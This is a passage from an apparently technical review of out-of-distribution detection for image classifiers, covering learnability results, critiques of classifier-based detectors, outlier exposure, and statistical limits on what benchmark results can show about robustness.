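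Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach somewhat more hopeful conclusions by relaxing the definition of learnability. They let the amount of training data needed depend on the situation instead of requiring one amount to be enough for all situations.

| Assumption | Amount of data may vary | One amount for all situations |
|---|---|---|
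| No overlap | not learnable | not learnable |
| A gap of more than a fixed distance $\tau$ | learnable | learnable if the in-distribution has limited extent |
| No overlap, and the in-distribution or the outliers have a smooth density | learnable | learnable if the in-distribution has limited extent |
| No overlap, and the in-distribution fills a convex region and has a density | learnable | not learnable |

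The first row disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. The algorithm for the second row accepts only inputs within $\tau$ of a training example. Outliers are more than $\tau$ away from every in-distribution input, so the algorithm never accepts an outlier. It accepts more in-distribution inputs as the training set grows.

It is difficult to find a measure of distance that produces such a gap. Pixel distance seems unsuitable, since the nearest-neighbour detector in OD-test did little better than chance on larger images. A trained network's features may work better, but the gap then depends on what the network has learned. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may do well because benchmark datasets happen to have helpful properties.

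### What a classifier has reason to learn

The theorems apply to algorithms in general. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object specifically to detectors built on classifiers. A classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart. Its confidence measures how strongly its output favors one label, and a feature distance measures how unusual an input's internal features are. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from another distribution.

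They illustrate this with small classifiers. One was trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which does not require features that separate cats from dogs. With dogs as the outliers, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%. Another network, trained on automobiles and trucks, confidently labelled dogs as trucks. A classifier can also be appropriately uncertain about the label of an in-distribution image. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and detectors based on the network's outputs separated these from outliers with an AUROC of only about 60%.

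To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both in-distribution images and outliers. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC on a hard set of ImageNet outliers was more than five points short of perfect. Their claim that no detector using those features could close this gap is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

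Another experiment kept only the feature directions that worked best for detecting a given outlier set, which raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average. But on a small vision transformer, the directions chosen for one set made detection worse on textures and plants. Without examples of the outliers, a developer cannot know which directions to keep.

Some of the evidence may reflect flaws in the test data. Detectors based on the network's outputs did no better than chance on the "striped" class of textures. But some images in that class show zebras, which are ImageNet objects, so accepting them may have been correct.

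### Outlier exposure and the exception of MNIST

Li and colleagues also tested whether training on outliers solves the problem. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using three random seeds. The training outliers came from TIN-597, a collection of images from 597 ImageNet classes that OpenOOD v1.5 uses for this purpose. The test outliers were CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, house numbers, textures, scenes and the handwritten digits of MNIST.

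Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six sets but not on MNIST. Li and colleagues suggest that the digits are too different from natural photographs. *GEODE* (2026) cites similar evidence that outlier exposure works less well as test outliers become less like the training outliers. But this difference cannot be the whole explanation, because a network trained with 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers detected uniform noise almost perfectly, and uniform noise is also very unlike a photograph. That network must have learned a cue for noise, and the classifiers trained with TIN-597 may have lacked one for digits.

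Outlier exposure also reduced classification accuracy by more than 10% on images that still showed CIFAR-10 classes but came from other collections or had been damaged by noise, blur and similar effects. These images are not outliers, so a useful classifier should label them correctly. Accuracy also fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, although it had risen slightly in the earlier comparison with Tiny Images. The drop therefore probably depends on which outliers are used and on other training details.

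Adding a "none of these" class worked only for outliers similar to those used in training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

### Replies to the critique

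Broad pretraining weakens the objection that a classifier's training doesn't encourage it to learn the right features, because learning thousands of other classes does encourage this. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining generally improves detection but argue that it doesn't resolve the mismatch in objectives. Their examples are most convincing for networks trained from scratch on only a few classes.

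A score can also be useful without measuring exactly the right quantity. Label uncertainty helps to detect many CIFAR-100 photographs, even though it isn't the probability of being an outlier. The critique gives a reason why that success might not extend to other kinds of outlier, but it doesn't invalidate the results measured on CIFAR-100.

Balachandran replies that some failures come from badly built tests. In a benchmark of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 32.6% because the supposed outliers belonged to a class the network had trained on. Removing the class from training and refitting the detector raised the AUROC to 91.1%. But Balachandran's corrected tests also support part of the critique. In 19 settings, a classifier trained on labelled outliers reached AUROCs of 87% to 100% using one set of signals from the network, and no detector without such labels matched it.

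Others disagree about what detectors are for. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* argues that they are more valuable for catching subtle changes that lower a network's accuracy than for recognising new classes. In a case study on finding polyps in medical images, this use cut the expected cost per patient, sometimes by 40% or more. Li and colleagues would often prefer a network that handles such changes correctly to one that flags them. The two aims are compatible if the detector flags only the changes that the network cannot handle.

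Researchers also still disagree about the role of uncertainty in detection. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, recommends model uncertainty as the best method for detection. *Position* (2026), subtitled "Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough", argues for modelling inputs and labels jointly, because uncertainty about the label does not show whether an input belongs to the training domain.

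### Many images, few kinds of outlier

A test result has two sources of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. One comes from testing on a sample of images. If a detector accepts 26% of 10,000 CIFAR-100 photographs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.26 \times 0.74}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0044$$

so an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 25.1% to 26.9%. That is a precise estimate for this network on CIFAR-100. The other uncertainty concerns kinds of outlier, and further CIFAR-100 photographs do nothing to reduce it.

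Suppose there were a well-defined population of kinds of outlier, and researchers drew six at random. A detector passes a test if its score on that kind is above some chosen standard. If it would fail on a share $q$ of all kinds, the probability that it passes all six tests is $(1-q)^6$. The largest $q$ for which six passes are still at least 5% likely is

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.39$$

If the detector passes all six tests, it could still fail on up to 39% of the kinds of outlier, at 95% confidence. That limit rises to 58% if it fails one of the six, and to 63% if it passes all its tests but there are only three.

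| Randomly drawn kinds, all passed | Share of kinds that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 17 | 16% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Testing more networks doesn't help either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) evaluates 1,176 combinations of 21 detectors and 56 networks, but on only eight sets of outliers. If one combination passed all eight, the corresponding figure would still be 31%.

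These calculations are optimistic because real test sets are not random draws, and there is no list of all kinds of outlier to draw from. Researchers use datasets that are available, familiar and easy to compare with earlier work. Several may share a source, as Tiny ImageNet and TIN-597 do, or a weakness, as black and grey images do. Researchers also check results on the standard benchmarks while developing new methods, so published methods tend to be ones that pass.

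Detectors that succeed on familiar image sets may fail on other kinds of data. *MOOD* (2026) applied standard detectors to models that predict properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that used no labelled outliers had a median AUROC within one point of chance.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much a detector's performance drops on kinds of outlier it wasn't fitted on. They fitted a linear detector on half of the images in each outlier set and tested it on the other half, then repeated the test with a detector fitted only on the other outlier sets. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, the average AUROC fell from 94.5% to 74.7%. A detector that used no outliers scored 80.8%, so fitting on outliers had made the detector worse at detecting new kinds.

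For ImageNet, the linear detector fell from 98.9% to 91.7%, still above the 89.1% for the detector that used no outliers. Tuning a single number on a separate validation set caused no such loss on either benchmark. Even a test that leaves out a whole outlier set covers only the kinds of outliers in the benchmark.

### How an average can hide a failure

The way researchers summarise several test sets also affects which detector looks robust. The AUROCs in this example are invented:

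| Test outliers | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 98% | 87% |
| Textures | 99% | 89% |
| Scenes | 98% | 88% |
| House numbers | 99% | 90% |
| Uniform noise | 99% | 91% |
| Low-frequency noise | 47% | 89% |
| Average | 90% | 89% |
| Minimum | 47% | 87% |

Detector A has the better average, although it does worse than guessing on low-frequency noise. The failure shows in its minimum score of 47%. Adding more test sets that it handles well would raise its average but leave its minimum unchanged.

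*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) shows that an average over several outlier sets can be a poor predictor of the result on a new one. The network that did best on other outlier sets had a mean FPR95 of 21.2% on them, but even with the best of 21 detectors, it had an FPR95 of 65.0% on the new benchmark.

The minimum has drawbacks too. It can only stay the same or fall as researchers add test sets, so a fair comparison needs the same sets for every detector. One mislabelled or contaminated set can determine the minimum, and so can one unlucky training run that leads to a low score on uniform noise. The minimum also doesn't account for how often each kind of outlier occurs. If low-frequency noise never reaches a system, its operator might reasonably prefer detector A. Publishing every score along with the minimum lets readers make that choice.

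### Three claims about robustness

The word "robust" can refer to quite different claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Robust on these test sets | new images from every set, settings fixed beforehand, repeated training runs and separate scores | all other kinds of outlier |
| Robust to small changes | a proved bound for a stated size of change, or strong attacks as provisional evidence | larger changes and new images |
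| Robust to unknown outliers | random tests from a stated population of outliers, or a theorem whose assumptions hold for them | outliers outside that population or those assumptions |

Evidence for one claim does not automatically support another. Outlier exposure did well on unaltered noise and badly after small changes to it.

The last claim is the hardest to support, but an operator can make a limited version of it that covers only the system's own inputs. Suppose the operator keeps a month of inputs, picks 299 outliers from them at random, and finds that the detector caught them all. At 95% confidence, the detector missed at most about 1% of that month's outliers. This estimate weights each kind of outlier by how often it occurs in use, and the operator does not have to list the kinds. It stops being reliable when the inputs change, for example after someone installs a new camera.
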